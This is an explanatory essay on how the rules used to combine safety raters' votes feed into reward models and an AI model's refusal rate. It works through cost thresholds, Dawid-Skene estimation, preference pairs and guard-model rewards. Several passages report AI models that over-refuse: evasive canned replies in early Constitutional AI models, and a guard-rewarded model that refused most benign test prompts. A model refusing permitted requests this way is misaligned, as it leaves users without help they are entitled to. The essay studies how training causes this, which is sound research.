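The best argument for a strict rule is that missing a harmful item can do far more harm than mislabelling a safe one. A student whose harmless chemistry question is refused has to look elsewhere, but people may die if a model learns to explain how to make a nerve agent. A developer who weighs the two mistakes this way can reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one miss.

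How many depends on the costs. Let *h* be the probability that an item is harmful, given its votes. A "safe" label has an expected cost of *h* × C_miss, and an "unsafe" label has an expected cost of (1 − *h*) × C_false-alarm. The unsafe label is cheaper when

h × C_miss > (1 − h) × C_false-alarm

which rearranges to

h > C_false-alarm / (C_false-alarm + C_miss)

When a miss and a false alarm have equal costs, the threshold is 50 percent. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a miss that costs three times as much as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 25 percent. A ratio of 20 to 1 lowers it to 4.8 percent, and a ratio of 200 to 1 lowers it to 0.5 percent.

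The probability that an item is harmful depends on the share of raters who flag it, how often raters flag safe items, and how common harmful items are. So when one of three raters flags an item, the chance that it is harmful is not necessarily 33 percent.

### How much one flag shows

Suppose a project has 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. Three independent raters judge each item, and each rater flags 90 percent of the harmful items and 15 percent of the safe ones. On average, the votes fall as follows:

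| Flags | Harmful items | Safe items | Chance of harm | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, above which "unsafe" is the cheaper label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 552.7 | 0.02% | about 5,500 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 292.6 | 0.9% | 108 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 51.6 | 32% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 3.0 | 96% | 0.04 |

The any-flag rule labels about 447 items unsafe, of which 347 are actually safe. The majority rule labels about 152 items unsafe, of which 55 are actually safe, and misses about 3 harmful items. Switching from majority to any-flag catches almost all of those 3 but mislabels another 293 safe items.

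If a missed harm costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a lone flag does not justify treating an item as harmful, because it implies only a 0.9 percent chance of harm and the threshold is 4.8 percent. With the cost of a false alarm set at 1, the total error cost is 111 under the majority rule and 349 under the any-flag rule. At a ratio of 200 to 1, the threshold is below 0.9 percent, and the any-flag rule has the lower total, at 367 compared with 615 for the majority rule. The majority rule has the lowest total cost of the counting rules for every ratio between about 2 and 108.

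These figures depend on the share of harmful items. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were harmful, as might happen in ordinary traffic, a miss would have to be about 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm before a lone flag justified an unsafe label. If half were harmful, as in some sets of deliberately provocative prompts, 12 times as bad would be enough. A developer can therefore have good reason to use the any-flag rule on provocative data but not on everyday prompts.

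The number of flags required also depends on panel size. With five raters, a lone flag means four people passed the item, and the chance of harm drops to about 0.01 percent. Even a ratio of 200 to 1 would then require two flags.

The example may undervalue lone flags because it assumes all harmful items are equally easy to recognise. Suppose instead that raters flag 90 of the harmful items 96 percent of the time, but flag the other 10, such as the lethal drug combination that only a nurse would notice, 36 percent of the time. The average is still 90 percent, but an item with a lone flag now has a 1.6 percent chance of being harmful, and the ratio needed to act on that flag falls from 108 to about 60.

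A developer should also check whether the raters have already allowed for how serious each kind of error is. LionGuard's prompt encouraged its models to flag readily, and some guidelines tell raters to flag an item when in doubt. If raters flag weak suspicions because a miss would be serious, each flag is weaker evidence of harm. A developer who then adopts an any-flag rule for the same reason could be counting the seriousness of a miss twice.

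### Different rules for different harms

Missing an unsafe prompt does much more harm in some categories than in others, so a dataset can use different voting rules for different kinds of harm. A developer might label a request for help with a nerve agent unsafe after a single flag, but require a majority for the car-thief question, because a general overview would give a thief little help. *ProsocialDialog* similarly let one vote settle "needs intervention" but not "needs caution".

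The right vote threshold also depends on what the label is for. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024) studied which passages of fiction need content warnings. Annotators unanimously rejected a warning for 55 percent of passages and unanimously wanted one for 9 percent, so the number of votes required could change the label on the other 36 percent. The paper recommends a one-vote threshold for classifiers that assign warnings, and two or three votes for moderation tools. An unnecessary warning presumably does less harm than unnecessary moderation.

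Likewise, mistakenly labeling a prompt unsafe does less harm if the model can still give a partial answer than if it must refuse. A strict rule for one category also causes false alarms mainly on harmless questions about the same subject. For example, if one rater's flag were enough to label a prompt unsafe in the chemical weapons category, chemistry students would be affected most.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

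In the 1,000-item example, all three raters were equally reliable and their error rates were known. A real project has neither advantage. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. For safe-or-unsafe labels, it works as follows:

1. Guess each item's probability of harm, for instance by starting from the majority labels.
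2. Treat those guesses as correct. For each rater, calculate how often they flag harmful items and how often they flag safe ones. Also calculate the overall share of harmful items, π.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each item's probability of harm. Multiply π by the probability that each rater would vote as they did on a harmful item. Do the same for a safe item, starting from 1 − π. The probability of harm is the first product divided by the sum of both.
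4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures barely change.

Suppose raters A and B each flag 90 percent of harmful items and 5 percent of safe ones, while C flags 60 percent of harmful items and 40 percent of safe ones. Again, 100 of 1,000 items are harmful. Starting from majority labels, the method's first pass estimates that C flags 37 percent of safe items and that A and B flag about 3 percent, so it gives C's votes less weight. It assigns a 56 percent chance of harm to an item that only A and C flagged. With enough items, further passes lower this to about 24 percent, which is correct for these raters.

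| Who flagged the item | Majority label | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Unsafe | 96% |
| A and C | Unsafe | 24% |
| A only | Safe | 12% |
| C only | Safe | 0.2% |

The developer can compare these probabilities with the cost threshold. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, a lone flag from A justifies an unsafe label, but a lone flag from C does not. With equal costs, even two flags are not enough if they come from A and C. The method can therefore make labels stricter or more lenient than a majority vote would.

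It assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. If A and B miss the same kind of danger, as language models may, their agreement makes them look accurate and makes a third rater who notices the danger look careless.

The method also needs enough items to estimate the error rates. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) used five language models to rate the quality of summaries, dialogue and translations, and measured how well their combined ratings correlated with human ratings. On 1,600 summaries, the correlation was 0.555 with Dawid-Skene and 0.521 with a simple average. With only 50 summaries, Dawid-Skene's advantage nearly disappeared, at 0.529 compared with 0.526.

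Ahn attributes this to the size of the error tables, which have 25 cells per judge on a five-point scale. Ahn's alternative gives each judge one number for reliability and a few for how leniently it uses the scale, and it still reached 0.550 with 50 summaries. For safe-or-unsafe labels, both methods estimate only two numbers per rater, so the difference between them should be smaller. But harmful items may still be too scarce. If a tenth of 50 items are harmful, a project has only five to estimate how often each rater misses harm.

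### Whether there is one true label

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that every item has one true label, which raters either get right or get wrong. Kraus and Kroll argue that this assumption fails for tasks in which people draw on their own beliefs and experience. In DICES, Black raters flagged the "lynching tree" reply far more often than White raters. If such differences recurred in a mostly White pool, the method could treat Black raters as prone to false alarms and give their flags less weight on other items too.

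Many safety questions have a right answer because the developer's policy supplies one. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, classifying an ambiguous picture leaves some room for reasonable disagreement, and identifying sexist language depends heavily on who is asked. Judging whether a reply gives a drug dose that the policy forbids is close to the objective end, so it makes sense to speak of a rater's error rate on that task.

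A project can also base Dawid-Skene's starting error rates on human labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this when combining two language models' classifications of code comments. Without such a starting point, the method treats as "true" whichever labels best explain the raters' pattern of agreement.

A detailed policy can get raters to agree without producing sensible labels. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA defined television violence so precisely that their raters agreed well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Adding detail to a policy can therefore settle questions about what the policy says, but not whose view of harm it should adopt.

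### Crowd raters against trust-and-safety experts

A project can ask people who know the policy to decide. For the 350 DICES conversations with expert labels, one trust-and-safety expert proposed each label and a pool of five others checked it, according to Aroyo and colleagues. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared these labels with the majority votes of 104 crowd raters:

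| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The two groups disagreed on 119 conversations. The experts called half of all the conversations unsafe, and the crowd's majority passed three in five of those. Even with the same voting rule, replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' would about double the share of unsafe labels, from 24 to 50 percent, though the conversations were meant to be provocative.

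In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot said it might not be the best one to ask and wondered why the user wanted to know. The experts called the reply unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe. In another, the chatbot talked cheerfully about the user's Fourth of July fireworks, and the experts objected because fireworks are regulated goods.

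The experts cited bias about inherited attributes in 24.6 percent of conversations, and the crowd in 11.6 percent. The crowd more often cited harmful advice, or a chatbot that accepted abuse from the user. Both groups cited breaches of policy-specific guidelines at similar rates, but largely for different conversations, and their agreement on that question was only 0.13, where 0 means chance. A developer therefore can't recover the experts' labels by requiring fewer flags from the crowd.

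Wang, Díaz and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in expertise. The experts knew the company's policies, some of which crowd raters may never see, while the crowd knew from experience which remarks hurt people. On this view, expert labels are suitable for judging compliance with policy but should not automatically take precedence over the crowd's labels when judging offence.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were in simulated mental-health conversations, and two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on adolescents' mental-health conversations, held two rounds of calibration and still concluded that the ground truth of clinical safety "can be quite subjective".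 When an expert settles a split vote, another expert might have chosen a different final label.

### Reviewing only the disputed items

Expert time is expensive, so projects usually reserve further review for items on which the first raters split. In the 1,000-item example with three equally reliable raters, 76 items receive two flags. A perfect reviewer who checked them would correct 52 false alarms made by the majority rule. Checking the 295 items with one flag as well would find fewer than three more harmful items. Labelling all 295 unsafe would catch the same few but wrongly flag the rest, so a developer who worries about lone flags can use them to trigger a review instead of a label. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a similar approach for computer-security alerts, in which a person reviews highly uncertain ones even when they fall slightly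 below the cost threshold.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give unusually full counts for their review in *Guarding with Judgment*. They built a dataset of 27,819 requests and candidate answers, many with images, to train and test a guard model. Each item received one of four labels: "allow", "warn" (help, but with a warning or restriction), "review" (ask for clarification or verification) or "refuse".

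Two annotators from a pool of five labelled each item independently. They agreed on 23,787 items, or 85.5 percent. The other 4,032 went to adjudication, along with 932 on which the annotators agreed but a language model chose a different label. For each of these 4,964 items, a sixth person and a second language model each proposed a label. The three annotators who had not labelled the item then chose between the proposals without knowing the source of either.

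Of the 4,032 human disagreements, 1,468 were between "allow" and "warn", the most common pair, and only 82 were between "allow" and "refuse". If "allow" and "warn" both mean helping, and "review" and "refuse" both mean holding back, 43 percent of the disagreements did not affect whether the model should help. A project that offered annotators only "safe" and "unsafe" might have recorded many of these as agreement, or forced annotators to exaggerate small differences.

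Adjudication produced more refusals than always taking the more restrictive label would have. Both annotators had chosen "refuse" for 3,213 items, and only one had chosen it for another 1,349, which would have made 4,562 refusals under that rule. The finished dataset has 4,757, so at least 195 items were labelled "refuse" although neither original annotator had chosen it. Some of those labels may correct oversights, but the result suggests that careful review may not remove a tilt towards refusal.

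Other projects base the amount of review on how much the raters disagree. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, another model reviews an item when the first three model judges all disagree, and safety experts check 80 percent of such items by hand. For the benchmark in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, one person scores each response from 1 (safe) to 10 (unsafe). Two more people review the response if that score and the scores of two model judges span more than two points.

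When the human raters' scores fall into different bands, the final score falls in the majority band. If the safe, suspicious and unsafe bands each get one score, the final score is 5 or 6. Human scores of 3, 5 and 9 therefore produce a 5 or 6, whereas the maximum-severity rule would give a 9.

### Discarding split items

A project can also drop the items that divide its raters, as Foo and Khoo did with LionGuard's split texts. For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o label the images separately and kept only those on which the two agreed. Kraus and Kroll describe this approach as using disagreement to measure how hard an item is, then excluding the hardest items.

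The remaining labels are much more accurate. In the 1,000-item example, all raters agree on 629 items and only about 3 of those get the wrong label, compared with about 57 of all 1,000 under the majority rule. But the project loses 27 of its 100 harmful items and 344 of its 900 safe ones. At least one rater found each of those safe items suspicious, and a model needs such examples to learn which suspicious-looking requests it should answer.

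Keeping only prompts with unanimous votes removes most borderline prompts. The car-thief question, which has a flag rate of 30 percent, would get a unanimous vote from 17 percent of five-rater panels and 3 percent of ten-rater panels. A prompt with a flag rate of 50 percent would get a unanimous vote from only 6 percent of five-rater panels, and half of those panels would vote "safe" and half "unsafe".

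Discarding disputed items leaves the model with little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. Suppose the remaining data contains many questions about protecting a car, all labelled safe, and many requests for instructions to steal one, all labelled unsafe. A classifier that blocks any question about thieves' methods fits these examples as well as one that blocks only detailed instructions. Training may produce either one, depending on incidental wording or on what the model learned earlier. Unlike the any-flag rule, discarding therefore doesn't predictably make refusals more or less frequent. To find out whether it increases them, a developer would have to fine-tune a model on full-consensus items only and test it on disputed ones.

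Discarding split items from a test set can hide the disagreement. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents recognise risks and act safely, using a panel of language models as judges. Its main results exclude responses without a majority label. This avoids scoring agents against an arbitrary label, but makes the results less informative about the responses that are hardest to judge.

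A less drastic option is to keep split items but give them less weight. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) sets the cost of misclassifying an item from its votes, using the size of

log[(flags + 1) / (safe votes + 1)]

With five raters, the penalty for a mistake is 1.79 on a unanimous item, 0.92 on a four-to-one split and 0.29 on a three-to-two split. On an even split, the penalty is zero. This is reasonable when either label would be defensible, but the formula measures agreement, not the severity of harm. If only the nurse flags the lethal drug combination, the formula treats "safe" as the correct label and penalises a classifier that catches the danger.

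## From the combined label to the reward and the refusal

A label affects a model's refusals only through the training signal that a developer builds from it. The developer can train a reward model on pairs of responses, marking the refusal as better wherever the label is "unsafe". They can also train a separate model of harm, whose scores count against a response, or reward the language model whenever a guard model classifies its response as safe. In each case, an unsafe label on an answer favours refusing, but the method determines how strongly it does so and whether anything else in the reward favours answering.

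### Pairs in which the refusal wins

Suppose a developer has two responses to the car-thief question, a general overview and a polite refusal. The refusal wins the pair if the combined label is "unsafe", and the overview wins if it is "safe".

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar method that Nvidia used for one of its language models. For safe prompts, the preferred response was a harmless answer and the rejected response was a refusal written from a template. For harmful prompts, the rejected response was a harmful output. Classing the car-thief question as harmful would have removed a pair that trains the model not to refuse it, and might have added one that trains the model not to answer it.

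Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, also use. It gives each response a score *r* and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(refusal wins) = σ(g), where g = r(refusal) − r(overview) and σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The loss for a pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's. If the refusal wins a share *w* of many similar pairs, the average loss is

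L(g) = −[w × log σ(g) + (1 − w) × log σ(−g)]

This is the soft-label loss with σ(g) as the score, so it is lowest when σ(g) = w. Solving for the gap gives

g = log[w / (1 − w)]

The learned gap is therefore the log-odds that the refusal wins. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) also interpret the gap this way in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The gap favours refusing when it is positive and answering when it is negative.

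If the combined label always picks the winner, *w* is the chance of an unsafe label, or the average vote share if the developer trains on soft labels. With five raters, the gaps are:

| Flag rate | Vote shares | Majority | Any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −4.75 | −0.37 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −2.79 | +0.72 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | −1.64 | +1.60 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | −0.77 | +2.47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +3.43 |
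| 0.7 | +0.85 | +1.64 | +6.02 |

For prompts like the car-thief question, with a flag rate of 30 percent, only the any-flag rule makes the reward model prefer the refusal. The same is true at every flag rate between about 13 and 50 percent. Under all three methods, the reward model prefers the overview below that range and the refusal above it.

Vote shares and majority labels always favour the same response here, but majority labels produce a wider gap. Switching from majority labels to vote shares would therefore weaken the reward model's preference for answering the car-thief question, from −1.64 to −0.85. The rules differ more with larger panels. With eleven raters, the gap is −2.47 under majority labels and +3.90 under any-flag labels, but it stays at −0.85 under vote shares.

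These figures assume that the model can't tell the prompts apart, so it learns one average gap for all of them. A model that memorised each pair could instead learn a large positive gap for the prompts with unsafe labels and a large negative gap for the rest.

### From the reward gap to the refusal rate

When developers train a language model against a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and the model can only refuse or give the overview, the best solution is

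odds of refusing after training = odds before training × e^(g/β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same solution.

Suppose the starting model refuses the car-thief question 10 percent of the time and β is 1. After training, it would refuse 35 percent of the time with any-flag labels, 4.5 percent with vote shares and 2.1 percent with majority labels. A smaller β magnifies the effect of the reward gap between refusing and answering. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a β of 0.1 to train the language model Gemma-4-12B with DPO. At that value, the model in this example would almost always refuse with any-flag labels and almost never with the other two, because which response has the higher reward matters much more than the size of the gap.

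Real training runs normally stop well short of this solution, and a model can respond with a partial answer or a question about what the user needs. The formula is useful mainly for showing how a modest difference in reward could produce a strong tendency in the model.

### When the label does not pick the winner

The worked gaps depend on the assumption that a safe label makes the overview win. This assumption is reasonable if raters choose the better response overall, but not if they choose only the less harmful one, as in the BeaverTails harmlessness rankings. A refusal and a safe overview can both be harmless, and a rater who has to rank them on harmlessness alone may well put the refusal first.

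Suppose the refusal always wins when the overview's label is "unsafe" and wins half the time when it is "safe". The gap for the car-thief question is then +0.33 with majority labels, +0.62 with vote shares and +2.39 with any-flag labels. The refusal scores higher under every rule, so the developer needs a separate measure of helpfulness to make the model answer. The rule affects how much helpfulness is needed.

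The assumption also fails when one rater reads both responses and picks the better one. The any-flag rule doesn't apply then because there are no safety votes to combine. Even with several raters, the share who prefer the refusal can differ from the flag rate. A rater might consider the overview safe but too vague to be useful, while another who would flag it might still prefer it to a lecture.

Direct comparisons can still favour refusals if the instructions do. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes an Anthropic training method, reports that crowdworkers in the company's earlier work simply chose the more harmless of two responses. The resulting models often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". The paper suggests that the instructions led workers to favour evasive responses in many comparisons, and that the reward models learned to reward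 evasion. For later tests, the researchers told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two similarly harmless responses. If this explanation is right, no rule for combining votes could have fixed the earlier models' excessive refusals, because they resulted from the question that raters were asked.

Language models that act as judges may instead favour compliance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which one response complied, the other refused, and human annotators disagreed about which was better. On prompts from a harmlessness dataset, a model judge chose the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent; the rest were ties. The paper also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's model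 judge favoured complying in all of them.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this penalises developers who deliberately have their models refuse whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe. That policy applies the any-flag rule to the model's behaviour. If such a developer used this kind of judge to pick the winners of training pairs, the resulting reward could undermine the policy.

### Contested pairs in trained reward models

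According to the derivation, a reward model trained on vote shares should learn a small gap when people disagree about a pair and a large one when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this, using MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs where the annotators had only slight preferences.

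They trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotation as a separate example, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The gap between the two responses' scores was similar for contested and agreed pairs, even in models trained on every annotation. One model, trained on combined labels to predict helpfulness scores, had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on contested ones. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where different annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The model therefore distinguished ties from clear preferences better than it distinguished disagreement from agreement.

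Training on every annotation made the models less confident. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the lower confidence did not distinguish the contested pairs from the others. When Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to identify strongly contested pairs, the models trained on every annotation scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. Those trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and 0.48.

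Soft labels are seriously limited as a remedy for over-refusal if the reward model can't separate borderline prompts from clearly harmful ones. The gap of −0.85 for the car-thief question depends on that separation. If the reward model instead treats the question like three other questions about crime, on each of which the refusal wins 98 percent of the time, the average for the four is 81 percent, which gives a gap of +1.45. The refusal would then get the higher reward on the car-thief question, even though the question's soft label is accurate.

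The evidence comes mostly from disagreements about things other than refusal. In a sample of contested pairs, 38 percent of those from MultiPref and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2 involved how long or detailed a response should be. Only about 5 percent involved a choice between complying and refusing. The prompt for one of these was about what concepts a designer should use in a video game about overthrowing the US government. Disagreement over a question like this might be easier for reward models to predict than disagreement over length. The classifiers that Wulczyn and colleagues trained on Wikipedia comments learned something about how many people would see an attack in a comment, so the weakness may not extend to every kind of text or model.

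An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so a divisive answer and a mediocre one can score the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict both an average score and how widely opinions vary around it. It was somewhat better than an ordinary model at identifying contested pairs, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and about as accurate at predicting which response people preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains reward models to predict a mean and a standard deviation. A developer could use such a model to find contested pairs and handle them separately, but would still have to decide whether the language model should answer the prompts in them.

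Leaving contested pairs out of the training data may make the reward model worse. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models to judge summaries, each on 2,000 comparisons. The model trained only on comparisons with low agreement was clearly the least accurate. The most accurate was trained on a mixture that reflected the range of agreement in the full dataset, and it beat the model trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement. Contested comparisons therefore seem to help when mixed with ones that raters agree on. The study did not involve refusals, and each training set was small.

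### Clamped preferences in Constitutional AI

An older way of limiting overconfident rewards is to restrict the labels. *Constitutional AI* had a language model compare two responses and choose the less harmful one. The paper used the probability the model gave to each choice as a soft label, and found that this worked much better than labels of 0 and 1.

When the researchers asked the model to reason before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 percent, because it had usually settled on one response by the end of its reasoning. The researchers then clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20 to 80 percent slightly improved the results, and 40 to 60 percent improved them further. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses. These were informal judgments of response quality, and the paper does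 not present them as measurements of over-refusal.

Clamping at 60 percent limits the reward gap a model can learn from a single preference to log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Without clamping, the model would learn a gap of 4.6 from a 99 percent label. But clamping cannot correct a label that favours the wrong response. If a developer clamped the labels for the car-thief question, the gap would shrink from +1.60 to +0.27 with any-flag labels and from −1.64 to −0.27 with majority labels, so the two rules would still favour opposite responses. The clamped labels also contain no information about how people voted, since every confident judgment becomes 40 or 60 percent.

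### A separate cost for harm

Dai and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harm, as in BeaverTails, and called the harm model the cost model. Annotators seemed to find the two judgments easier to make separately. They agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, but only 61.7 percent when they had to give one overall preference.

The cost model learns from rankings of which response is more harmful and from safe-or-unsafe labels on each response. For a response with cost *C*, the part of the loss that comes from its label is

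−log σ(C) if the label is unsafe, and −log σ(−C) if it is safe

This part is lowest when *C* equals the log-odds of an unsafe label, by the same derivation as for pairs. Suppose 30 percent of raters would flag the overview of car thieves' methods, the same share as for the question. With five raters, the overview's cost would be −1.64 with majority labels and +1.60 with any-flag labels. Vote shares would give −0.85, although the method was designed for hard labels. A cost above zero means unsafe, so only the any-flag rule would classify the overview as unsafe.

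The rankings can shift these values, but Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a version of the loss with only the label terms in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, so the calculation applies to it directly. They also had people grade the safety of responses and found that the graders' verdict changed from unsafe to safe at a cost of zero. A cost model can learn to place the boundary roughly where people do, so it would probably also follow a stricter labelling rule.

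A positive cost does not by itself make the language model refuse. Dai and colleagues maximise average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit. In practice, training favours responses with a high value of

helpfulness − λ × cost

The weight λ rises while the average cost is too high and falls once it is low enough.

Suppose the overview scores 5 points higher than the refusal on helpfulness, and the refusal has a cost of −4, which corresponds to about a 2 percent chance of an unsafe label. The refusal becomes the better response once λ exceeds 0.9 with any-flag labels, 1.6 with vote shares and 2.1 with majority labels. Only the any-flag rule would therefore make the model refuse when λ is 1, while all three rules would when λ is 3.

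The labels can also affect λ. If a strict rule raises the cost of many borderline answers, the average cost goes up, which raises λ. The model could then start refusing prompts whose own labels had not changed. This is an inference from how the method works, and the size of the effect would depend on how common borderline prompts are in training.

Averaging can also lead to unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that a limit on average cost allows "safety compensation", in which very safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. A model whose refusals of clearly harmful requests had very low costs could therefore give the car-thief overview, at a cost of +1.60, and still keep its average within the limit.

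In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.1 to 2.5 percent. Human evaluators also rated the model as more helpful, so reducing harm evidently did not require refusing everything. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for cost, from 0.01 to 100, and found that the high weights made the model less harmful but also less helpful. A developer can therefore get a more cautious model from the same labels just by increasing the weight on cost.

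### A guard model as the reward

The simplest safety reward comes directly from a guard model. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team used its guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model that can answer immediately or reason first. The results below are for immediate answers.

The team took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, some plainly worded and some disguised to get past a model's safety training. They generated eight responses to each and kept only the prompts that had produced both safe and unsafe responses. They then compared two rewards:

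- The guard-only reward was 1 if the guard called the response safe and 0 if it called it controversial or unsafe.
- The hybrid reward was normally a helpfulness score from another model. An unsafe response could score at most −10 and a refusal at most −5.

| Measure | Original model | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
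| Safe responses, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals, according to WildGuard | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test of general quality | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The refusal rates cover all 2,210 test prompts, of which 2,000 were harmful and only 210 benign, so they don't measure over-refusal directly. But the guard-only model's rate of 96.6 percent means it refused about 2,135 prompts, and at most 2,000 of those were harmful. If WildGuard counted refusals correctly, the model must have refused at least 135 of the benign prompts, or 64 percent.

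The other two models refused so few prompts that every refused prompt could have been harmful, but many could also have been benign. To avoid this ambiguity, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* measures refusals separately on toxic prompts and on prompts that its benchmark treats as safe.

The guard-only model probably refused so much because nothing in its reward discouraged refusing. A refusal reliably earned 1, the maximum reward, and the training prompts were all harmful, so the model was never trained to answer benign ones. If the guard labelled the car-thief overview controversial, the overview would earn 0 and a refusal would earn 1. A more lenient label that counted controversial responses as safe would raise the overview's reward to 1, which would remove the incentive to refuse but create no incentive to answer.

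Under the hybrid reward, the label could decide which response scores higher. Suppose the overview has a helpfulness score of 0. If the guard labels it safe, it beats a refusal by at least 5 points. If the guard labels it unsafe, its score drops to −10, below a refusal that scores −5. A guard trained on any-flag labels would be more likely to label the overview unsafe than one trained on majority labels, so the choice of rule could still tilt the model toward refusing.

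The two judges almost completely agreed on the safety of the guard-only model, whose responses were nearly all refusals, but differed by 11.6 percentage points on the hybrid model. Judges have more room to disagree about a response that engages with a harmful request without refusing. If a developer trained the next guard on judgments of such responses, the rule for combining those judgments would matter more than it does for plain refusals.

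The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score and an explicit penalty for refusing, and either could account for much of the drop in refusal rate from 96.6 to 5.3 percent. The drop therefore does not measure the effect of counting controversial responses as unsafe. The reward's formula also penalises "unsafe" responses without specifying whether controversial ones count. To isolate the label's effect, the team would have had to train the model twice with the same reward formula, counting controversial responses as safe in one run and unsafe in the other, and compare refusals on benign prompts.

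## Tests of how the rule changes labels and trained models

One experiment comes close to that comparison but does not count refusals. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had several people rate the same responses, combined the ratings in five ways, and fine-tuned the same language models on each set of combined ratings.

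### The same ratings combined in five ways

The study's raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts, each with a model's response, and rated five qualities of each response. One was toxicity, which the instructions defined as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. Raters marked how much they agreed that the response was toxic on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All 1,761 prompt-response pairs related to gender, and each had at least two raters, with an average of 3.1. Raters gave different ratings to about 85 percent of the pairs.

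Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO on pairs of better-rated and worse-rated responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores 85 percent of the time.

| How they combined the ratings | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
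| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged the grades and rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common grade ("majority vote") | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Kept one rater's grade | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous items | about 260 | −0.039 |

The changes are measured against the same models without this training and pooled across all seven. The label counts follow from the study's totals and its rate of disagreement. The paper does not give the number of training pairs each version produced.

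Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and about as much as averaging the ratings did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filtering weaken training by suppressing minority views.

### How much information each version kept

The amount of data could explain much of this pattern. The unanimous version had only about 260 labels, a twentieth as many as the full set. If every model made the same number of passes through its data, the models with more data also trained for more steps and had more opportunity to move away from their toxic starting point. Ali and colleagues gave each group of raters the same number of ratings in another experiment that compared groups, but they did not equalise the number of labels across the five versions here.

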